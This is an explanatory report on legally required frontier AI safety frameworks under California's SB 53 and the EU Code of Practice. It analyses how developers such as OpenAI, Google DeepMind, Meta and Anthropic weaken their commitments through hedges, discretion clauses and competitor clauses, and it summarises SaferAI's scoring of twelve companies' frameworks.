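# Vague, Discretionary and Boilerplate Clauses in Legally Required Frontier AI Frameworks

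## What California and the EU require developers to publish

A frontier AI framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models explains how it assesses and controls the severe risks those models could pose, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Twelve developers now have frameworks, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies revise them.

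Frontier AI frameworks began as voluntary policies. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, they then became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to keep a framework and submit it to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. Signing is optional and is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

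Under both regimes, the developer rather than the regulator writes the thresholds and safeguards, and must then act on them. The strength of the duty therefore depends heavily on the company's own wording. A company that promises to test every model has a stricter duty than one that promises to test "where appropriate".

### Who must publish in California, and what

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026. The enacted text, held in AGORA's public archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Only large frontier developers, whose gross revenues together with those of their affiliates exceeded $500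 million in the previous calendar year, must publish a framework.

The framework has to address "catastrophic risk". Under the Act this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
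- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The enacted definition requires both the casualty figure and at least one of the three kinds of conduct. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists all four as alternatives, which makes the definition look wider than it is.

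A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. "Comply with" is the important part, because it turns a company's breach of its own text into a breach of the statute, with civil penalties behind it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice;
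2. defining and assessing the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of mitigations;
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including what triggers an update;
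7. securing unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. setting up internal governance so that staff carry all this out;
10. managing the risk from its own internal use of models, including models that get around oversight.

The list sets the topics but leaves the substance to the company. Under the fifth item, for example, SB 53 requires developers only to describe how they use third parties, and the relevant part of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* begins, "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts". SB 1047, the predecessor that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits by independent assessors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

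The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate," a hedge in the statute itself. If the developer makes a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new text with a justification. *California's SB 53* (National Law Review, 2026) describes this as a duty to update the framework within 30 days of any material change, which is a stricter rule. Under the enacted text, the 30 days run from a change to the framework, not from a change in the developer's models or in the risks. Zhu points out that the Act does not define "material modification."

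In California, developers may redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger public safety, national security or their own cybersecurity. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Readers should therefore usually be able to tell that something is missing.

With each new or substantially modified model, a large developer publishes a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use of its models. The public does not see these summaries.

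### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission describes the safety and security chapter as relevant only to the few providers whose models carry "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for dangers specific to the most advanced general-purpose models. Not all of those providers signed. MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported in July 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had committed to signing, that Microsoft reportedly would, and that Meta had refused. A developer that does not sign must still meet the AI Act's obligations, but has to show compliance some other way.

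The chapter's central document is the Safety and Security Framework. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, paraphrases its main measures in *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) and *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Signatories set "clear and measurable" thresholds of acceptable risk for each systemic risk, decide whether to proceed based on whether risks fall within those thresholds, and assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. SB 53 also lists thresholds but does not describe them as clear or measurable. The Code also names four risks that every signatory must assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, meaning the use of models to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. California's definition of catastrophic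 risk has no equivalent of harmful manipulation.

Signatories send the full framework to the AI Office. They must send each update within five business days, attach a changelog stating how and why the text changed, and reassess the whole framework at least every twelve months, as Zhu sets out. The Code calls on them to publish only a summarised version, and only where publication helps to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They may remove whatever would undermine their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information, but the summary need not show where they have done so. Removing such details is understandable, since a detailed account of how a company filters requests about pathogens would also help someone trying to get past the filter.

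One document can serve under both regimes. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as both its frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code. A vague paragraph in it is therefore the operative text in California, but the EU's AI Office may hold a more exact version.

### The documents now in use

The table lists the current documents of seven large developers. Titles, versions and dates come from Zhu's manifest, an inventory of every public framework version as of September 2026. The legal roles listed for Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents are based on the companies' own statements.

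| Developer | Document | Version and date | Evidence of its legal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 2, 24 July 2026 | Company names SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Company names SB 53 and the Code |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | None in the manifest |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2, 7 April 2026 | None in the manifest; Meta declined to sign the Code |
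| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2026 | Changelog cites "regulatory obligations" |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | None in the manifest; older than SB 53 and the final Code |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June 2026 | Title and vocabulary |

The evidence for the last five is indirect. On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI reissued its Risk Management Framework under a title close to the statute's own term. Its June 2026 version uses the EU's term "systemic risk". Microsoft reduced its scheduled reviews from every six months to at least every twelve, citing regulatory obligations, but both regimes use a twelve-month interval, so the change does not show which one Microsoft had in mind. Amazon's text dates from the voluntary period, which is reason enough to check whether the company has since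 published something else for California. In each case, a sentence in which the company designates a text as its framework under a particular law is better evidence than the title, since Microsoft and OpenAI use the same title.

### Voluntary policy and statutory framework

Anthropic and OpenAI each maintain two documents, only one of which is the company's designated framework under SB 53. When Anthropic released its compliance framework in December 2025, it stated that this document would serve for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what it believes best practice should be. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, explains that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and that separate compliance frameworks deal with statutory definitions. OpenAI (2026)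 describes its older policy, the Preparedness Framework (currently version 2, from April 2025), as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. The newer document applies the relevant parts to specific regulatory duties.

The choice of text changes what a critic can allege. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. Its compliance framework covers cyber offence and harmful manipulation as well. Someone who looked only at the better-known policy would miss Anthropic's tiers for cyberattacks, and someone who quoted that policy's promises as legal duties would be citing the wrong document. (The voluntary text is not wholly outside the law, since SB 53 also forbids materially false statements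 about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.)

The companies' legally required frameworks and voluntary policies are less separate than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI's statutory framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for further detail on deployment governance, which leaves unclear whether that appendix binds the company. Anthropic's binding compliance framework follows changes to its voluntary policy. Version 3.4 of the voluntary policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and sixteen days later Anthropic revised a threshold for automated research in the compliance framework to match.

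### Hedges, discretion clauses and boilerplate

The basic unit for analyzing these texts is the commitment, a statement in which the developer commits to a practice, in wording that ranges from "must" to "may". OpenAI's promise to reassess its governance framework at least once every 12 months is a strong commitment because it includes a specific action and a deadline.

A *hedge* is a word or phrase that weakens a commitment. OpenAI writes that it estimates systemic risks "where appropriate and practicable" using risk tiers, which are defined levels of capability or risk to which a developer attaches safeguards. Without that hedge, OpenAI would be committed to setting tiers for every systemic risk it covers. It has tiers for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but not for harmful manipulation. It justifies the omission by calling its approach to manipulation exploratory and arguing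 that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

A *discretion clause* leaves the company free to decide whether or how a commitment applies. It can do this without a weak verb. For example, OpenAI's finding on whether a model has reached a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so two reviewers with identical test results could reach opposite findings and both comply with the clause. OpenAI has reasons for this discretion. Its evaluations measure proxies for dangerous capability, and it reports having treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, though the clause would also permit treating them as under it.

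*Boilerplate* is standard text that could appear in any developer's framework and contains nothing specific to the developer that published it. For example, OpenAI's section on security includes the sentence "Continuous monitoring and improvement ensure that controls adapt to changing risks", which any firm with a security department could use unchanged. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, has released an example framework into the public domain, with sample language and placeholders drawn mainly from the Code and secondarily from SB 53 and existing company policies. METR does not consider the text state of the art and does not recommend it apart from regulatory requirements. Because any developer may copy it, a sentence that appears in two companies' frameworks may come from METR's example or from the legal texts METR used.

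## How to classify hedged and discretionary clauses

Comparing two frameworks, or holding a company to one, requires classifying each sentence by the same rules. The codebook from Zhu's study of revisions provides such rules, and its method for identifying commitments and grading their strength works just as well on a single document. But the grades depend on the verb, and much of the weakening in current frameworks comes from other parts of the sentence, so a reader needs a second pass to catch it.

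### Which sentences are commitments

Zhu counts a sentence as a commitment if the developer is its grammatical subject ("we", the company's name or a named internal role) and it either contains a verb such as "will", "aim", "may" or "consider", or describes a practice in the present tense. Conditional promises of the form "if X, we will Y" count too. Zhu excludes sentences that describe risks, define terms, set out what other parties should do, or report a past evaluation.

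Those exclusions rule out some reassuring passages. OpenAI's statement that it has treated doubtful cases as over a threshold describes past conduct and does not bind the company to repeat it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) recommends very strong security for a model able to automate the company's AI research, then adds that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". The "must" applies to the field, and Google DeepMind's own part is a recommendation.

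Definitions are not commitments, but they set the strength of the commitments that use them. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, Meta will deploy a model that could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe only with tested safeguards. The glossary defines the phrase as being "a material factor" in the outcome. Changing that definition would also change Meta's main thresholds.

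The rule about the grammatical subject is hard to apply to passive sentences. "The model is not deployed" does not mention the company, yet only the company could deploy it. Zhu evidently did not apply the rule literally, since the codebook's calibration examples include a Google DeepMind sentence, "The safety case will be updated through red-teaming", whose subject is not the company. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risk is acceptable. Red-teaming is testing that tries to make a model or its safeguards fail.) A sensible practice is to supply the missing actor and include the sentence if that actor could only be the developer. Each sentence included this way is worth recording, because someone who applies the written rule strictly will end up with a shorter list.

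### The ladder from "must" to "may"

Each qualifying sentence falls into one of four ranked categories, depending on its main verb. The examples come from texts now in force. Google DeepMind uses the term Critical Capability Level (CCL) for a risk tier at which a model without safeguards could pose a severe risk.

| Rung | Verbs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, strongest | must, will, commit to, or a practice in the present tense | Google DeepMind: the framework "will be reviewed at least once a year" |
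| 2 | intend to, aim to, expect to | Google DeepMind: "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" |
| 3 | may, could, consider | OpenAI: "we may from time to time conduct lighter-touch model evaluations" |
| 4, weakest | recommend, encourage | Google DeepMind: "We recommend a security level for each CCL" |

Zhu puts the plain present tense on the top rung, alongside "will", because companies use it in policy documents to state their standing practice. A developer that writes "we encrypt model weights" has therefore promised as much as one that writes "we will encrypt model weights".

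When a clause combines several verbs, the weakest one determines the strength of the commitment. Meta "will aim to fully explain" the scope and design of its evaluations, which commits it only to trying. Google DeepMind "may also consider disclosing" information to outside organisations, so it need not even consider disclosure.

### "Including" and "for example"

Frameworks often use lists, and the words that introduce a list determine whether its items are binding. Zhu treats a list introduced by "including" as part of the commitment. The list may be incomplete, but the developer has guaranteed every item it named, so dropping one would change the commitment. A list introduced by "for example", "e.g." or "such as" only illustrates the commitment, which would be the same without it.

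OpenAI's entry on protecting unreleased model weights shows both rules in one sentence. OpenAI encrypts the weights both in storage and when it moves them, monitors continuously, and controls who has access. It puts "e.g." before its list of access controls, which names multi-factor authentication, approval by several people and detailed logging. Under the codebook, this commits OpenAI to encryption and to some kind of access controls, but not to multi-factor authentication.

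Google DeepMind uses a looser form when it describes the safeguards it will develop for a model that reaches a misuse tier. These "may include measures such as" safety training, monitoring, user verification and bug bounties. Because "may" makes the measures optional and "such as" makes them examples, the company could comply without adopting any of them, as long as it developed some suite of safeguards.

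### How a firm-looking sentence loses force

Zhu decided against coding only the strength of the verb, because that would have missed changes in a commitment's scope, who carries it out and what follows from a result. Verb strength alone also misses these features in a single text, so after placing a sentence on the ladder, a reader should look for words that loosen the commitment. These words fall into seven kinds, and one sentence often contains several.

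*Permissive verbs* come from the two lowest rungs, and a company that uses them complies whether or not it acts. OpenAI writes that its risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which rules out nothing. Some uses of "may" are harmless. Google DeepMind "may run early warning evaluations more frequently" if progress speeds up, which adds an option to its firm duty to assess a new frontier model before its first external release. A quick check is to imagine the sentence deleted and see whether the reader loses a guarantee.

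*Conditions* are phrases such as "where appropriate" that determine whether a commitment applies. Their effect depends on who decides whether the condition holds, and by what test. Google DeepMind introduces its risk management process by saying that it conducts the process "as appropriate, throughout the model development process". Taken alone, that phrase would put everything after it in doubt. A later sentence, which sets a firm duty to assess a new model before release, is a better basis for holding the company to account, although a footnote lets an internal body waive the duty for low-risk releases, for instance to a few trusted testers.

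It also matters which models a condition applies to. For models in its second-highest tier, "High", Meta will start protocols for tighter access to the weights, without qualification. For its highest tier, "Critical", it will do so "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Cost can therefore limit the protection of the models Meta rates most dangerous, but the table of thresholds contains no such limit for the tier below.

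*Undefined standards* are terms like "acceptable", "sufficient" and "holistic judgment", which label the company's conclusion without explaining how the company reaches it. Google DeepMind will deem its safeguards adequate if the evidence suggests that the added likelihood of harm "has been reduced to an acceptable level", but it does not say what level that is. It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. In places, a standard can be exact enough that someone with the test results could tell whether the company followed it. Meta, for example, gives a model simple hacking challenges with ten tries at each. If the model reaches a 75% success rate in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" risk and will not proceed with the planned deployment until it has finished harder tests.

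*Reserved final decisions* make the outcome depend on what the company's officers choose instead of on a stated result. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's risk tier before safeguards are applied. Later, one or the other decides whether to ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve deployment. The Chief AI Officer supervises the Director, so the same chain of command both classifies the model and approves its deployment.

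Google DeepMind's framework does not name who approves external deployment. Deployment goes ahead only after "the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable", and the governance section states that responsibilities are clearly defined at all levels without identifying who holds them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study of twelve companies by the risk management nonprofit SaferAI, found that it is often unclear who has the final say or a veto over serious steps such as pausing development. Naming an officer does not narrow the discretion, but it tells an investigator whose signature to ask for.

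*Deferred specification* is a promise to work out a safeguard later. Google DeepMind writes that "the specific mitigations we implement may be determined when a T/CCL is reached". (The T stands for "Tracked", a tier for significant but less severe risks.) It explains that it cannot always foresee what models beyond the current frontier will need. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be pragmatic, but point out that it leaves outsiders with nothing to assess until the risk has arrived. Meta also defers some of its work on models that might escape human control. Its near-term plans include developing safety cases "in advance of models exhibiting capabilities" that its most demanding tests look for. This clause at least sets an order of events, so an outsider who learned that a model had shown the capability could ask whether the safety case had been written.

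*Exploratory labels* mark a section as provisional. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind apply one to harmful manipulation, in nearly the same words. Google DeepMind still defines a tier for manipulation and recommends a security level for it, and its rules for accepting risk cover every misuse tier, including this one. Its label means that the section is likely to change, not that any of it is suspended. OpenAI applies the label but defines no manipulation tier, although it writes that it reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether to accept a risk. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It defines these in full but does not say whether reaching one has the same consequences as reaching a settled tier.

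A developer can use an "exploratory" label to justify leaving out risk acceptance criteria. An earlier Google DeepMind framework, which Stelling and colleagues scored, called its tiers for misaligned models exploratory and said that for this reason "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". Version 3.1 of the framework has an acceptance rule for such models.

### Competitor clauses, and which still stand

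The seventh kind ties a company's safeguards to what rivals do or to what is already available. The rationale for a competitor clause is that protecting one's own model prevents little harm if the public can already get the same dangerous capability from someone else's. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall together when several developers measure themselves against one another. Anthropic and Meta both rewrote their clauses in 2026, so older commentary quotes text that no longer applies.

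| Developer and document | Wording | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, on deployment | If similarly capable models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" | In force |
| Google DeepMind, same document, on security | Security may be adequate if measures "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" of similar capability or risk | In force |
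| Google DeepMind, same document, on recommended security levels | Levels may change if comparable public models "have weaker security applied" | In force |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (2025) | A model had to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Replaced as the main standard in April 2026; survives in part of the Critical tier |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2, section 4.3 | Allows OpenAI to adjust safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones (Zhu's summary) | In force in the voluntary policy; absent from the statutory framework |
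| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (2025) | If a rival lacked equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | Superseded in February 2026 |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (2026) | Anthropic will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | Version 3.4 keeps an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors" |

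Google DeepMind has the most extensive set of clauses comparing its models with rivals'. Its deployment clause makes this comparison only for misuse, since the corresponding list of factors for models that speed up AI research leaves out rivals' models. Its security clause covers both. In that clause, the comparison follows an "e.g.", so under the list rule it is an illustration, and the operative words are "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". A model that reaches a critical tier can therefore pass if it meets the recommended security level, if the company judges its security adequate, or if the company decides that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. The security clause also doesn't specify which other models count, so as worded, matching a poorly protected one would be enough.

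Meta's change log records that "substantially contribute to" replaced "uniquely enable" as the primary standard for the High and Critical tiers. The new standard is much broader. If three companies' models could each help someone carry out an attack, none of them uniquely enables it, but all three might contribute substantially. "Uniquely enable" now appears only in one of the two tests for the Critical tier. A model reaches that tier if continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or if deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned setting. A model that fails the "uniquely enable" test can still be placed in the High tier and need safeguards before release.

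Meta also keeps a "net new" criterion, under which its framework covers an outcome only if nobody can currently cause it with existing tools. This resembles a competitor clause, but "existing tools" here does not include general-purpose AI, so a rival's release cannot change which outcomes qualify.

OpenAI's SB 53 framework has no clause on rivals' conduct. One of its weapons tiers measures the help a model gives to novices against the tools available in 2021, so later releases cannot shift the baseline. The clause on rivals' conduct in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains in force as company policy. OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices, which leaves open whether it could use that voluntary clause to explain a change in safeguards under the SB 53 framework.

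Anthropic's change reversed the direction of the clause. GovAI explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Version 2.2 of the policy softened this with the escape quoted in the table, on the grounds that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", a passage Stelling and colleagues also quote. The duty then held unless rivals fell short. Under version 3.0, as Zhu reproduces it, the duty to delay applies when Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The clause uses "will", which is on the top rung, but whether the duty begins depends on Anthropic's reading of its competitors, and when it ends depends on what Anthropic believes about its lead.

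*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, argues that the change is smaller than it seems because earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The post also acknowledges that Anthropic had made it easy to think the policy was a binding unilateral promise. All of these Anthropic clauses are in its voluntary policy, not its SB 53 framework.

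### A worked example: OpenAI on safety mitigations

Section 2.5 ("Safety mitigations") of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is six sentences long and covers the central question of when OpenAI will release a dangerous model. The last column records whether an outsider could show a breach from published material without OpenAI first agreeing on what a word like "appropriate" means.

| Sentence | Rung | What weakens it | Breach provable in public? |
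|---|---|---|---|
| 1. OpenAI implements "appropriate safety mitigations", taking its release strategy into account | 1 | Undefined standard | No |
| 2. It tailors them to the model and its deployment, "as appropriate", to bring risk to "acceptable levels" | 1 | Condition; undefined standard | No |
| 3. A model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels "is not deployed" unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk" | 1 | Two undefined standards | Yes, if OpenAI publishes the adverse finding |
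| 4. OpenAI relies on various techniques to see whether it needs more measures, including monitoring and expert consultation | 1 | No frequency or minimum extent | No |
| 5. A model within acceptable levels "may be approved" for further development and internal use, and may be deployed | 3 | Permissive verb; undefined standard; no named approver | No |
| 6. OpenAI documents why the risks are acceptable and what could foreseeably undo that justification | 1 | Expert advice only "as available and appropriate" | No |

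One of the six sentences qualifies, the one on deployment, but only an unusual set of facts would show a breach. OpenAI would have to publish a finding that a model's remaining risk exceeded acceptable levels and then release the model without further measures. OpenAI does publish details of its assessments when it launches a model, so this evidence could in principle appear, but the finding depends on OpenAI's own holistic judgment.

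A regulator able to demand internal records could check more of these sentences, bringing the count to three. Sentence 4 names particular activities after the word "including", so records showing that OpenAI had no threat intelligence monitoring at all would show a breach. Sentence 6 requires a written justification that lists the conditions that would undo it, and the regulator could check whether that document exists and lists them. An outsider cannot, because OpenAI does not promise in that sentence to publish the justification.

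The regulator, too, would be unable to enforce the sentences about "appropriate" measures unless it were willing to substitute its own view of what was appropriate. Nobody could break sentence 5, because it grants OpenAI a permission. It is mainly useful to a critic for what it implies about development. Sentence 3 stops deployment when risk is too high but does not mention further training, so a critic can find a limit on training only by reading sentence 5 as allowing development to continue *only* within acceptable levels of risk.

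Five of the six sentences are on the top rung of the ladder. Judged only by its verbs, the section looks strict, which is why counting "will" against "may" is a poor way to measure how much a framework binds. OpenAI does make some commitments that anyone can check. In the same framework, it commits to publishing a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, and anyone who had kept the old version could see a missed deadline. However, that commitment covers paperwork, not the model releases that section 2.5 addresses.

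### Where two careful readers would differ

A reader who applies Zhu's subject rule literally would find only four commitments in section 2.5, because the subject of sentences 3 and 5 is "the model". That reader would exclude sentence 3, the only one whose breach could become public, and report that none of the four commitments has this property. A reader who supplies the missing actor would keep sentence 3. Whether they also keep sentence 5 depends on whether giving oneself permission counts as a commitment. The codebook counts "may" sentences, which favours keeping it.

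Sentence 4 could also be classified the other way. A more generous reader might treat credible press reports of abandoned monitoring as public evidence, which would make the count two. The table gives the stricter answer because the sentence states no frequency or minimum, so a report that OpenAI had cut back its monitoring would not prove that it had stopped relying on it.

Sentence 6 is grammatically ambiguous. The justification draws on recommendations from OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group "and external experts, as available and appropriate". The hedge may apply only to the external experts or also to the internal group. If it applies to both, OpenAI could write the justification without hearing from either.

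The hardest case for the list rule is in Meta's framework, in its criteria for accepting risk on BioTIER, a test of whether a model refuses dangerous biology requests. Meta writes that, "as an illustrative example", these criteria include at least 80% refusals or safe responses, and 40% under a typical set of attacks. "Example" suggests that the numbers only show what a criterion might look like, while "includes" suggests that Meta must meet them. Meta's thresholds for loss of control are easier to classify as illustrative, because Meta introduces them with "such as" and later calls them "example thresholds".

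Disagreements like these are normal. Stelling and colleagues, who score discretionary wording lower, acknowledge that reasonable evaluators might differ where language is ambiguous, and they publish the quotation and reasoning behind every score so that others can check it. It is unknown how consistently different people would apply the codebook, because Zhu was the only human coder in Zhu's study and the rest were language models. Anyone applying it should therefore record, for each sentence, the exact wording, the document's version and date, the rung, the kinds of weakening and the evidence that would prove a breach. Where two readers still disagree after comparing notes, an enforcer should expect the company to argue for the weaker reading.

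## How outside raters score frameworks for specificity

Zhu's codebook grades the strength of promises sentence by sentence but doesn't rate a document as a whole. Several outside groups do rate whole documents. Of these, the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, examines wording most closely. It grew out of ratings that SaferAI released in July 2025, which Semafor covered at the time in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025).

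### How SaferAI turns a framework into a percentage

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one as promised under the 2024 AI Seoul Summit commitments. Seven are the large developers whose current documents appear in the first section. The other five are the chipmaker NVIDIA, the language model company Cohere, the coding start-up Magic, the South Korean internet company Naver, and G42, an AI group in the United Arab Emirates. The raters scored each framework on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 company-criterion pairs.

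The criteria adapt risk management standards from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall into four groups, and each group makes up a quarter of the total score:

- *risk identification*: how the company classifies known risks and looks for unknown ones;
- *risk analysis and evaluation*: how much risk it will accept, and what measurable thresholds follow from that;
- *risk treatment*: its safeguards, and how it checks that they still work;
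- *risk governance*: who decides, who can challenge the decision, and what the company discloses.

Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion requires a framework to state a risk tolerance, the most risk the company is willing to accept, for each area. This could be, for instance, a number of deaths from biological weapons or a sum of economic damage from cyberattacks. A described scenario is enough to meet this criterion, but a separate one requires a figure that combines severity with probability.

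The scoring went as follows:

1. One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance.
2. For each pair, the researcher chose one of seven scores. A score of 0% means that the framework does not mention the matter, 10% that it barely acknowledges it, and 25% that it gives limited information. At 50% the information is decent but has important gaps, and at 75% it is detailed with minor gaps. The top two scores, 90% and 100%, are for excellent and exemplary treatment.
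3. Two more researchers reviewed every score for consistency between companies, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained.
4. The team weighted each criterion by its importance for managing risk and averaged the results.

The raters read only the frameworks. SaferAI's first round of ratings, in 2024, also counted research papers and the reports that companies publish with each model. Stelling and colleagues excluded these because a framework is a standing commitment, while a model report may describe something the company did once. They also wanted to avoid favouring companies that publish a lot. This makes the study well suited to judging vagueness, since a company cannot make up for a vague clause with good work described in other documents.

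Stelling and colleagues mark down discretionary language because frameworks are supposed to let outsiders examine a company's plans before a risk arises, but they leave the size of the deduction to the rater. On some criteria, a company can also earn credit in more than one way. For example, a framework that promises little in-house testing can still get full marks if it provides for robust third-party testing.

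### What a hedge costs

The criterion on sharing information with governments and other companies shows how the scores spread.

| Company | Score | Raters' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Firm promises to share threat intelligence with industry partners and more detailed information with the UAE government |
| Anthropic | 90% | Will notify a US government body if a model needs more than its baseline protections; will share weapons-related capabilities of concern |
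| Amazon | 75% | Describes concrete ways of sharing threats with other developers and government agencies |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | Lists the types of information, but the recipients are vague ("appropriate government authorities") |
| OpenAI | 10% | Mentions working with government and industry but does not specify what it would share |

Seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less. Stelling and colleagues explain that the low scorers use phrases like "may" and "aim to", or describe outside parties as sources of advice instead of recipients of information.

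The raters were evidently looking for what the company will share and with whom, as well as for a firm verb. Google DeepMind only "aims" to share, which is on the second rung of Zhu's ladder, but it got half marks because it listed the kinds of information. OpenAI lost most of its marks for not saying what it would share, so changing "may" to "will" in its text would have helped little without that information.

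SaferAI's method can differ from Zhu's, as in the 90% score for Anthropic. Anthropic promised to share information about certain capabilities with "organizations such as AI Safety Institutes and the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body. Under Zhu's list rule, "such as" makes both recipients examples, so Anthropic could have kept its promise by telling only some comparable organisation. A strict coder would therefore rate the promise as looser than the score suggests.

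Detail can also make up for a missing commitment in these scores. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and G42 all scored 50% on how precisely they define safeguards against misuse, but for different reasons. G42 defined its measures in detail for three of its four risk levels. Anthropic did so for its lower tier but gave only broad outcomes for the next. OpenAI described "potential safeguards" without committing to them, and Google DeepMind listed measures that its response "may include". A 50% can therefore mean a firm commitment that is detailed for only some risk levels, or a detailed list of measures the company hasn't committed to.

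Hedges lower scores more on criteria about involving outsiders. G42 scored 25% for outside vetting of how it monitors its safeguards, because it will seek expert advice only "as deemed appropriate". OpenAI also scored 25% for having outsiders repeat its safeguard tests, which it will do only if it considers the tests necessary and "high quality third-party testing is available".

A single hedge hardly changes a company's overall score. If all 65 criteria counted equally, the 80-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI on information sharing would change the difference between their totals by about 1.2 points. The real weights differ, but the effect is of the same order of magnitude, so the criterion scores are more useful than the totals for judging wording.

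### Overall results

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%, and no company scored above 50% in any of the four groups.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the highest score achieved by any company on each of the 65 criteria would score 54% under the usual weights, three times the median. This is their main argument that companies could write firmer frameworks now, since each of these provisions already appears in some company's published framework.

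The combined best practice would score 75% in governance, against a median of 20%, but only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation, against a median of 17%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance scores are low because companies have not adopted practices such as audits and risk committees, which have a long history in banking and aviation, while risk analysis scores may be low because nobody has yet worked out how to do some of it for AI.

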